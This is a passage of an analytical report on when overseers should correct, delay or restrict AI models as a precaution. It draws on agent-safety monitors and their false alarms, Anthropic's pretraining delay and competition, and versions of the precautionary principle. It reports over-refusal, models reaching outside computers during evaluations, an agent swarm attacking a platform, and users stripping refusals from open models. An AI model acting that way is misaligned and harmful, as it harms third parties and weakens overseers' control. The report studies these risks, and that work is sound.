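Existing monitors produce many false alarms. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 510 alarms from programs that watch AI agents for unsafe behaviour. Between 39 and 58 percent of the alarms came from safe runs, depending on the monitor and the test set. Raising the alarm threshold would not have helped much, because true and false alarms often received similar scores.

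A larger share of a monitor's alarms would be false where unsafe behaviour is rarer. Suppose a fifth of the runs in a test set are unsafe and half of the monitor's alarms are false. The monitor is then four times as likely to flag an unsafe run as a safe one. If only 1 run in 100 were unsafe, about 96 percent of its alarms would be false.

Yan and colleagues cite research by Chancey and colleagues (2017) that links repeated false warnings to lower trust and less willingness to respond. They did not test this on people who review alarms about AI agents, so the size of the effect in that setting is uncertain.

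Even a moderate drop in staff's willingness to act on later warnings could matter. Suppose the developer in the worked example will later build another model with a 5 percent chance of the same kind of flaw, which a monitor would reveal. If an unneeded correction now makes staff 10 percentage points less likely to act on the monitor's warning, the expected harm rises by 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $50 million. Adding this to C raises the break-even probability from 3 to about 3.5 percent. If staff became only 1 percentage point less likely to act, the extra cost would be $5 million, which is too small to affect most decisions.

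Users can also bypass safeguards they find unreasonable. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, someone whose harmless question was refused could often get an answer by resending it without the picture. Someone with a harmful question could do the same. When a model's weights are public, users can remove most of its refusals, as Yoon and colleagues did for their comparison. Neither study measured how often frustration leads people to bypass safeguards, but over-refusal gives people with legitimate questions a reason to weaken safeguards that also block harmful ones.

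Checking an alarm before making an expensive correction reduces needless corrections. In Lamaakal and colleagues' tests, a controller that acted directly on its monitors intervened needlessly on 15 to 19 percent of steps. Adding a human check lowered the figure to between 9 and 13 percent and almost eliminated unsafe steps. The check also limited the damage from unreliable monitors. Heavy noise in the hospital test's monitoring data raised needless interventions from 10 to 18 percent of steps, but unsafe steps rose only from none to two.

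Yan and colleagues' method reduces reviewers' work without changing the monitor. It learns from runs that people have confirmed as safe and puts the alarms most likely to be false at the front of the queue. When reviewers could examine only 5 percent of the alarms, it found a third more false alarms than the best competing method. It only reorders the alarms and cancels none, so a genuine alarm near the front of the queue still reaches a person. This protection fails if reviewers start to assume that everything at the front is false.

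## How does competition change what a precaution costs?

The worked example has so far assumed that the developer has no rivals. But several companies sell similar models, and a developer that retrains, restricts or delays its own may lose customers to them. Competition makes a correction more expensive for the developer. It can also leave everyone else worse off if the customers move to a model that is more likely to have a flaw.

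### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the second of two essays on slowing AI development, Amodei wrote that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time. He did not attribute the delay to an incident or to a credible concern about one. The company would wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

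Other work continued in the meantime. UA.News reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller experiments also continued, and Amodei conceded that they would make up some of the lost time. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that staff also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

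Amodei also announced a second step (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). For 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR had recently estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its researchers attributed much of the gain to AI itself.

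The 14-day rule is a precautionary correction because it restricts a finished model whether or not anyone has found a flaw in it. For two weeks, a flawed model cannot shape its successors through capabilities research, but it could still do damage in the exempt safety work, for example by producing errors that nobody notices.

The delay fits the definition less well because the model did not yet exist, so it had no flaw to remove and nobody could have evidence about it. Before pretraining, overseers can change only the chance that the finished model will have a flaw, and a six-week delay changes that chance only if the developer uses the time to improve its data, methods or tests. The delay was also partly meant to protect the weights from theft, which falls outside the definition because stolen weights are dangerous in the wrong hands even if the model has no flaw.

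Anthropic also had evidence about models of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had urged every frontier company to act as if it had suffered OpenAI's July incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that, according to Anthropic's October share prospectus, the company had suspended some cybersecurity evaluations after its own models reached outside computers. That correction responded to evidence of a problem, but the later delay applied the same worry to a model that had done nothing wrong.

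### The price to Anthropic

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and between 12 and 23 percent of a 6- to 12-month lead.

Anthropic had accepted a similar loss before. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account of nine safety decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The hold was not precautionary in this report's sense,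 because Anthropic knew about the dangerous capability. It also gained only limited time, since by October Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security weaknesses.

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) and NDTV both say the delay was to protect the weights from theft, and Amodei's essay five weeks later added alignment as a reason. Anthropic warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as TechCentral.ie reports in *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, and that pauses could delay revenue. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A company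 that relies this heavily on new models loses a lot by being late, although customers upgrading from one Claude model to the next doesn't show that they would leave for a rival.

The formula for the price of a delay can represent competition as a higher δ, the yearly loss of value from being off the market, which the worked example set at 20 percent. If competition pushed δ to 60 percent, a three-month delay would cost up to $276 million instead of $95 million, the total cost of retraining would rise from $200 million to $381 million, and the break-even probability would rise from 3 to 4.8 percent. Much of the extra $181 million would be business that rivals gain. A regulator adding up the costs to everyone would leave that part out, but the developer would count it, so the two could agree on the chance of a flaw and still disagree about whether to retrain.

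Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, to $106.45, but the rise is poor evidence that investors thought the delay cost nothing. Since the prospectus came out on 26 October, investors had known about a delay of more than a month. The index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced funds that track them to buy. The price had also swung widely since the listing on 19 November, and had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before. Some buyers may have liked the prospect of a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals. In any case, a share price reflects what owners expect to earn, so it leaves out any loss to users and any change in the risk to the public.

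### Was the delay real, and was it long enough?

Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. The blogger accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

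A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, raised the more specific doubt that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and been about to spend its computing power on training them further anyway. This matters because, by Eslamimehr's result about delays, a hold costs nothing if the developer would not have launched before it ended. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a sham pause announced so publicly.

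Outside evaluators could be a better check than waiting for a whistleblower. Amodei's September essay proposed embedding them in AI companies with roughly the access of employees, and he called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Such evaluators could confirm the original start date and check which research jobs used a new model in its first 14 days. The Tech Trenches blogger found nothing in the November essay about anyone checking the 14 days. That weakens the rule as an example, because a rival has little reason to match a restriction it cannot confirm.

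Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, criticizes the steps as too small. He writes for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and models ways of slowing it. The project's median estimate is that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is probably so small because research continues during the delay, so the run uses better methods when it starts.

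The 14-day rule has a larger effect in the same model. If Anthropic followed it throughout the time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These delays are medians of wide ranges and depend on assumptions about how fast AI improves itself, but they are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

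Lifland's figures measure how much later dangerous systems would arrive, but Anthropic's stated aim was to make one model safer. Six weeks of better security and training could lower that model's chance of a flaw even if they barely delayed dangerous systems. Applying the break-even rule requires the size of that reduction, which Lifland's figures don't measure, so they can't show whether the delay was worthwhile as a precaution.

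### When a safer developer makes the total risk larger

Suppose that a correction lowers the chance of a flaw in a developer's model from p to p₁, but a share s of the developer's activity moves to a rival whose model has a flaw with probability q. Activity here means the work that people do with the model, weighted by how much harm a flaw could do in it. The average chance of a flaw across that work falls only if

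(1 − s)·p₁ + s·q < p

When the rival's model is riskier than the corrected one, this rearranges to

s < (p − p₁) / (q − p₁)

In the worked example, retraining lowers the chance of a flaw from 5 to 3 percent. If the rival's chance is 8 percent, then under the replacement condition total risk falls only when s, the share of activity that moves to the rival, is below 40 percent. If half the activity moved, the average chance would be 5.5 percent, and the overseers would have spent $200 million and increased the risk.

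The limit is lower still once the overseers count that $200 million. Retraining had a net benefit of $200 million when no activity moved to the rival, and each percentage point that moves adds $10 million of expected harm, so retraining stops being worthwhile when 20 percent has moved. The table gives both limits for rivals of different quality.

| Chance of a flaw in the rival's model | Share that can move before total risk rises | Share that can move before retraining isn't worth its cost |
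|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 50% |
| 8% | 40% | 20% |
| 12% | 22% | 11% |
| 20% | 12% | 6% |

The less a correction lowers the chance of a flaw, the less movement to a rival it takes to cancel the benefit. If six weeks of extra work lowered that chance only from 5 to 4.5 percent, the limit against the 8 percent rival would be 14 percent before counting any cost. Withdrawing the model sets p₁ to zero, so the limit is p/q, or 62.5 percent.

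The condition assumes that a flaw does harm in proportion to use. This is reasonable for bad medical advice but much less so for a model escaping its overseers, which might be about as likely with one million users as with two million. In that case, the rival's model adds nearly the same risk whatever the developer does, so losing customers to it matters less than the condition implies.

Nobody has measured s for a precautionary correction, but there is some indirect evidence. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the companies' promises to slow down unsettled some of their startup customers. Customers can also switch quickly. At Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, open models handled more than half of the text in August, up from 13 percent in April, according to TechCentral.ie. Precaution did not cause that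 shift, and lower prices probably did, since Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending on the platform. The value of s also depends on whether it is measured in revenue or traffic, because a developer can lose much of its traffic and keep most of its revenue.

Where activity moves matters as much as how much of it moves. TechCentral.ie, citing the research institute Epoch AI, reports that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. Once activity has moved to an open model, no developer can restrict or withdraw that model, so a flaw found in it later would be much harder to correct.

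Rivals' troubles also affect s. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, which left customers with one fewer alternative. Google, however, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### Is a unilateral stop a bad bet?

Another LessWrong commenter, Roger Dearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop on its own. He argued that stopping unilaterally is a bad bet if things have an 80 percent chance of going right when Anthropic moves quickly but only a 60 percent chance when anyone else in the race does. The figures are illustrative, although Dearnaley says Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe at 15 to 25 percent.

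If Anthropic stops, it contributes no risk itself, and the remaining risk is s times 40 percent, where s is now the chance that a rival builds the decisive system in its place. This is below Anthropic's 20 percent whenever s is below one half. Dearnaley's conclusion holds only if replacement is more likely than not, and his comparison of 80 with 60 treats it as certain. With several well-funded rivals a few months behind, a high s is plausible, so his conclusion may well be right for a complete stop.

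But the same rivals make it unlikely that Anthropic would have got there first anyway. If it has a one in three chance of getting there first, staying in the race leaves a 33 percent chance of disaster (a third of 20 percent plus two-thirds of 40 percent). Dropping out raises this to 40 percent if the others carry on as before, which adds less than 7 points instead of 20. Dropping out would lower the total risk if it led the others to slow down enough to bring their own chance of disaster below 33 percent.

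Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether Anthropic's presence makes its rivals safer or more reckless. Amodei's theory is a "race to the top", in which other companies copy responsible practices because job candidates, customers and journalists reward them. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off. In his view Anthropic's safety practices are still badly inadequate, so the company draws others into racing towards superintelligence while raising them only to a standard that is too low. He adds that Amodei himself admits a company can encourage good practices from second place. Neither writer measures the effect on rivals, which could easily outweigh the effect on Anthropic's own models, since rivals together do more AI development than Anthropic does.

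The estimates also come from interested parties. A fourth commenter guessed that Amodei puts the chance of disaster at under 1 percent if his company reaches superintelligence first. If that chance were 40 percent with a rival first, stopping would reduce risk only if the chance of replacement were below 2.5 percent. The leaders of every frontier company could reason this way about one another and conclude that their company alone must not stop, but they cannot all be right that theirs is the safest. A developer that relies on the replacement condition to reject a precaution should therefore get its estimate of q from someone outside the company.

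None of this is a reason to avoid a short delay. Dearnaley's argument concerns a complete stop, and a developer can delay a model by six weeks without letting a rival take over the field. A developer can also look for precautions that customers hardly notice. One example is the 14-day rule, under which Anthropic keeps a new model out of capabilities research for two weeks but can still sell it.

### Keeping activity from moving

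Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires of itself as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The replacement condition gives some support to considering the size of the lead. When a developer is far ahead, its customers cannot get an equally good model elsewhere, so a pause moves little activity. When rivals are level, s may be large. But a lead measures only how easily customers could switch. If the closest rival were just as careful, activity could move without raising the risk, and a pause could be right with no lead at all. Because US companies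 are rarely more than a few months apart, the revised policy might never require a pause.

Companies can try to reduce s through a conditional pledge, in which each promises to slow down if the others do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators on its own and to everything else only if the whole industry joins. The Tech Trenches blogger had called an earlier Anthropic pledge of this type "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. However, the replacement condition doesn't require unanimity. In the example, a pledge could take effect once enough rivals had joined to bring s below 20 percent. Its drafters would have to account for customers moving to companies that hadn't joined.

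OpenAI proposed a shared limit on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. UA.News describes the proposal as flexible limits on how much smarter than people such a system could become. If every developer kept to a common limit, none could win customers by exceeding it, so s would be close to zero for the most dangerous systems. Below the limit, competition would continue. But Altman and Brockman gave no number, timetable or means of enforcement, so for now nobody could tell whether a developer had broken the commitment.

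Amodei wants a law that would make US companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. No US competitor could then overtake a cautious developer by skipping the wait. Companies could still sell the model in the meantime, so customers would have little reason to switch. The law would also remove the need to estimate each model's chance of having a flaw, because the wait would apply to all of them.

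Lifland's group estimates that if such a wait began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland supports the wait but wants it to be longer.

### Objections to a compulsory wait

Foreign developers would not have to wait, so if Chinese companies kept their present speed, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up 29 to 83 percent of a 6-to-12-month US lead. Activity, or the lead itself, could then move to developers the law doesn't cover. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways, such as restricting chip exports. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, far more than the US lead allows. He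 would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing to China.

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, objects that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. The objection is especially strong for precautionary corrections. When one developer corrects a sound model, users lose less from the delay because they can switch to a rival's model, but when a regulator wrongly blocks every comparable model, they have no alternative. The waiting period is much less exposed to this problem than a block because it leaves the models on sale.

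Le Pogam also expects established companies to write the rules to suit themselves. The Tech Trenches blogger similarly argues that Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its share offering, can easily pay for government tests, embedded evaluators and a long wait, while a smaller company trying to reach the frontier would have to meet the same requirements with a fraction of the money. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares most startups but not the few that might challenge the leaders. If those few were also the least careful, holding them back would lower q. If they were more careful than the leaders, it would remove a safer alternative.

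Anthropic's own lobbying gave critics another reason for suspicion. In October Politico reported that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress under which only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A court could hardly find such a risk without evidence about the particular model, so the bill would have allowed corrections based on evidence but almost no precautionary ones. It would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei's November essay treated federal law as a minimum that states could exceed.

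He also proposed letting the government block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland supports giving it that power but doubts that thresholds are the best way to slow development now, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested judgements. He prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Regulators could enforce a cap without deciding whether any given model was safe, which helps when nobody can see the danger. But the cap would slow research on sound models as much as on flawed ones.

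## What does the precautionary principle add to a comparison of costs?

Many environmental regulators cite the precautionary principle as their reason for acting on dangers that nobody can yet prove. It is a family of principles under which scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to postpone preventing it. The idea took hold in West Germany in the 1970s, in response to problems such as acid rain and pollution of the North Sea, and it now has more than twenty definitions. Some are close to the break-even rule, while others would keep every AI model off the market.

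### Three versions of the principle

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) arranges the best-known definitions of the precautionary principle by strictness. The weak form comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under the declaration, states facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The declaration does not specify who has to prove what.

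The strong form of the principle comes from the Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed in Wisconsin in 1998. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if some causal links remain unproven. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. It does not mention costs or require the harm to be serious or irreversible.

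Brent Blackwelder, then president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, described a stricter version of the precautionary principle to a US Senate committee in 2002. He wanted decision-makers to block a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

### What each version requires after a clean audit

Suppose the model in the worked example has passed an audit that detects 70 percent of flaws, which leaves a 1.6 percent chance of a flaw. Under the Rio version, the overseers cannot refuse to act just because nobody has proved a flaw exists, but they need only take cost-effective measures. Kaivanto takes this to mean measures whose benefits exceed their costs, which makes the Rio version the same test as the break-even rule. Retraining fails this test because it breaks even at a 3 percent chance of a flaw. The $50 million restriction passes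 because it would prevent about $93 million of expected harm.

Under the Wingspread version, the developer would have to show that the model is safe. The statement sets no standard of proof, so overseers would have to choose one. Kaivanto reports that the confidence courts require ranges from 90 percent to more than 99 percent across legal systems. The table shows how good an audit would have to be for a clean result to meet three such standards, or to give certainty.

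| Required confidence that the model has no flaw | Detection rate needed if the starting chance of a flaw is 5% | Detection rate needed if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | No audit needed | 53% |
| 99% | 81% | 91% |
| 99.8% | 96% | 98% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Blackwelder's version of the precautionary principle requires certainty, so only an audit that never missed a flaw could clear the model. Since no such audit exists, every model would stay off the market, including older ones with long safe records. Retraining would not help, because nobody could prove the retrained model safe either.

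A developer might object that a model with a clean audit poses no "threat" that would call for precaution. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a ruling by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that the duty of precaution applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A model with a clean audit gives no such indication itself, so overseers would have to point to the record of related models, as they do for any precautionary correction.

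The main argument for placing the burden on developers is that it gives them a reason to look for problems. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form of the principle partly because it makes clear to firms that they must research the risks of their products. An AI developer under this burden would have to measure how often its audits catch planted flaws. According to Kaur, laboratories almost never report this rate.

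Druzin and colleagues add that developers hold most of the information about their products, though this argument is weaker for a flaw that the developer cannot see either. They acknowledge that reversing the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support to count as law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to infer a reversal from a precautionary approach.

Drug approval shows that a milder burden of proof can work. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) explains that US drug developers must run laboratory tests and supervised human trials before selling a drug, and keep watching for harm afterwards. They have to show that the drug meets an acceptable standard of safety, which is much easier than showing that it will never hurt anyone.

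### Precautions have risks of their own

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong form of the principle because he thinks it "leads in no direction at all". Every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against unproven risks forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between.

Correcting an AI system carries its own risks. Retraining can introduce a new flaw, a delay can send users to a riskier rival, and withdrawal can take a useful tool away from a doctor. If overseers had to prove an action safe before taking it, they could not retrain, delay or withdraw the model, or even leave it alone.

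*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) gives the example of a new heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives, but with a 0.001 percent chance that its trials missed a serious long-term danger to millions of patients. A regulator who looked only at the worst case would reject the drug.

Sunstein's objection is much weaker when only one of the options could be catastrophic. Restricting a chatbot's access to bank accounts inconveniences people but does not put millions of lives at risk. As Druzin and colleagues point out, Sunstein himself proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. Under this principle, regulators would keep a large margin of safety and choose the cheapest way to achieve it. The principle supports restrictions more than retraining, since a retrained model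 may have a new flaw as dangerous as the old one.

### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

Japan's response to the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident shows how large the cost of a precaution can be. All of the country's nuclear plants stopped operating, although the accident had happened at only one. Closing the others resembled correcting an AI system as a precaution, because the evidence against them came mainly from the failure of a related system.

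Power companies replaced nuclear energy with fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) treated the price increase as an outside shock that households had not caused, and used it to estimate how higher prices affected energy use and deaths. People used less energy, and more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less.

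In a research brief on the study, Neidell and colleagues compare the deaths from higher electricity prices with those from the accident. Nobody had yet directly attributed a death to radiation, but projections put the eventual total at 130, and the evacuation caused an estimated 1,232 more. Extrapolating their results to the whole country, they conclude that within four years higher prices probably caused more deaths than the accident, which implies an average of more than 340 a year.

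The comparison leaves out the purpose of the shutdown, which was to prevent another accident. Closing other reactors could not undo the deaths at Fukushima. Measured in lives alone, the shutdown was worthwhile only if it prevented more than 340 expected deaths a year, equivalent to one accident as deadly as Fukushima every four years. Japan had experienced one accident of that size in more than four decades of nuclear power, so this threshold is hard to meet. The risk of a much deadlier accident near a large city could change the result, but the study does not estimate that risk.

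The brief also counts the evacuation deaths as part of the accident, although the evacuation was itself a precaution. It may have prevented some deaths from radiation, but it seems to have killed many more people than the projections attribute to radiation. The comparison leaves out some things that would strengthen the case against the shutdown, such as deaths from burning more fossil fuel. It also leaves out contaminated land and lost homes, which count in favour of preventing another accident.

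The *Journal of Health Economics* published the study under a narrower title that better suits the evidence, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021). The study measured part of the harm from one precaution, and the result depended on how Japan carried it out. Closing the same reactors while subsidising heating for vulnerable people might have led to fewer deaths. Similarly, a developer can reduce the harm from withdrawing a model by giving customers notice and a substitute.

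The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* notes that declining to use a technology can also do serious long-term harm, and asks which choice about nuclear power is the precautionary one, given the danger of climate change. Regulators who look only at the risks of reactors or of an AI model would miss the harm of not using them.

### Planning for the worst case

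Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, offers a narrower principle that avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes. He defends maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept.

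For an unseen flaw, the easiest condition to meet is the lack of reliable probabilities. Common harms do not meet it, though, because a few hundred independent prompts that produce no such harm are strong evidence against them.

Phillips-Robins doubts that this condition ever holds in practical policy. A person at a crossing must either cross or wait, and the choice reveals a rough estimate of the danger. Similarly, overseers who care about average losses and decline to retrain the model in the worked example are acting as though the chance of a flaw were below 3 percent. But Gardiner's condition concerns whether they have a reason to believe that probability is right, and their choice doesn't give them one.

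Whether overseers should care about gains above the guaranteed minimum depends on the correction and on whose gains are being considered. Users lose little from a three-month wait if the previous model remains available, but the developer may lose a lot, especially if most of its revenue comes from new models. A long halt could also delay medical advances, which few people would consider a small loss.

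Many corrections do not guarantee any minimum outcome. The table gives the worst outcome of four actions in the worked example, assuming that withdrawal gives up the model's full value of $2 billion and prevents all of the harm.

| Action | Worst outcome | Expected loss if the chance of a flaw is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Retrain it | $20.2 billion | $800 million |
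| Restrict it | $14.05 billion | $750 million |
| Withdraw it | $2 billion | $2 billion |

Retraining lowers the expected loss, but maximin ranks it last because its worst outcome is that the flaw survives and the overseers have also spent $200 million. Maximin favours withdrawal whether the chance of a flaw is 5 percent or one in a million. Gardiner's conditions would exclude the one-in-a-million case if the estimate were reliable. Phillips-Robins notes a similar problem with pandemics, where no policy rules out the worst case, so maximin gives no guidance.

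The remaining condition, that the other options be unacceptable, holds for a flaw that could kill millions of people, but not for bad advice or a failed software update, which people accept as risks of many useful products. Even for a catastrophic flaw, the condition favors withdrawal over the other options only if withdrawal would prevent the catastrophe. It might not prevent it if the developer's customers would move to an equally dangerous rival.

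Gardiner's conditions therefore support maximin only in the few cases where a model could cause a catastrophe, nobody can estimate the chance of it, and the model's overseers can remove the danger without losing much. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's principle doesn't capture people's intuitions about the standard environmental cases, and that a handful of practices from navigation capture them better.

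*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk aversion is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than aversion to unknown probabilities. On that view, overseers could give extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring the others, even when they know the probabilities. The weight η in Fudenberg and Liang's model works similarly.

### Two errors and three zones

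Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a statistical method for deciding whether a noisy reading indicates something real, to work out when a regulator should act before the evidence is in. The regulator's evidence about an innovation takes the form of a single score. Harmful innovations tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, so the regulator can make two errors: stopping something harmless or permitting something harmful. If p is the chance that the innovation is harmful, the best decision depends on a cost ratio:

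R = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of stopping a harmless innovation / cost of permitting a harmful one]

The regulator should stop the innovation if its score is at least R times as likely to come from a harmful innovation as from a harmless one. If R is very small, almost any score meets this condition, so the regulator should stop the innovation without waiting for the evidence. The regulator should let the innovation proceed if R is so large that almost no score meets the condition, and should wait and monitor if R is in between.

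The waiting zone is wider when science can better distinguish harmful innovations from harmless ones. The table uses Kaivanto's formulas, on the assumption that evidence is not worth waiting for if its chance of pointing the other way is at most 1 percent.

| Chance that a harmful innovation scores higher than a harmless one | Stop if R is below | Proceed if R is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | 1 | 1 |
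| 64% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 76% | 0.06 | 17 |
| 92% | 0.0013 | 770 |

When scientists cannot tell harmful innovations from harmless ones, the waiting zone disappears and the decision depends only on the cost ratio, so the result is identical to the break-even rule. In the worked example, failing to retrain a flawed model is about 32 times as costly as retraining a sound one. With a 5 percent chance of a flaw, R is 0.59, so the overseers should retrain if they have no informative test. With a test that ranks models correctly even 64 percent of the time, they should run it first.

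A clean audit raises R by lowering p. R is about 2 after a clean audit that would detect 70 percent of flaws, and 0.84 after one that would detect 30 percent. If no informative tests remain, the overseers should use the same rule as before, which means retraining the model only after the weaker audit.

Kaivanto stresses that regulators cannot decide whether to take a precaution until they know which one they are considering, because each has its own costs of error. Any new danger the precaution creates raises R, which makes stopping harder to justify. The weak form of the principle therefore avoids Sunstein's objection, because the regulator weighs the risks on both sides and does not treat every risk as a reason for prohibition.

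The strong forms do not fit the model. Some people refuse to trade certain values against anything else, which amounts to giving one of the errors an infinite cost. The model also shows how distrust can polarise a debate. People who believe the science is worthless have no reason to wait for it, so they call for a ban or for complete freedom, depending on which error they think is worse. Kaivanto concedes that interest groups will also dispute the costs.

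### Models with too many uses

Regulators can keep an innovation in the waiting zone by limiting its scale. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product under supervision, usually for six months, so that a mistake does limited damage while the regulator learns. Britain's medicines regulator opened one for AI medical devices in 2024.

Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit particular applications of AI but not the general-purpose models behind them. To calculate R, a regulator must be able to list what could go wrong. A general-purpose model has an open-ended range of uses, and its users include careless and malicious people. Some models also run on people's own computers and spread easily across borders. AEI, a US think tank, similarly recommends regulating specific applications of language models case by case.

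This difficulty also affects the break-even rule, where H stands for the harm a flaw could do across every use. But overseers do not need a complete list of harms to judge whether H is above the $10 billion at which retraining breaks even. If they cannot judge that, they can limit the model to a few uses whose dangers they understand.

Regulating applications alone would miss some flaws. If a defect arises in pretraining, every product built on the model may inherit it, and a supervisor who sees only one product may mistake it for a fault in that product alone.

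### The innovation principle

Opponents of precaution have proposed a rival principle. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Castro and McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, warn that precaution will reduce innovation and adoption, holding back economic growth and social progress. In the passages Druzin and colleagues quote, Castro and McLaughlin blame support for precaution on exaggerated fears and a failure to see that existing or more precise rules could deal with real problems.

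According to Kaivanto, Castro and McLaughlin also draw on Adam Thierer's idea of "permissionless innovation". Thierer would allow experiments unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and would deal with any problems later. Kaivanto calls this a mirror image of the version of the precautionary principle that demands proof of safety. For a model with a clean audit, Thierer's approach would rule out nearly every precautionary correction, because hardly anyone could make a compelling case against the model without evidence about it.

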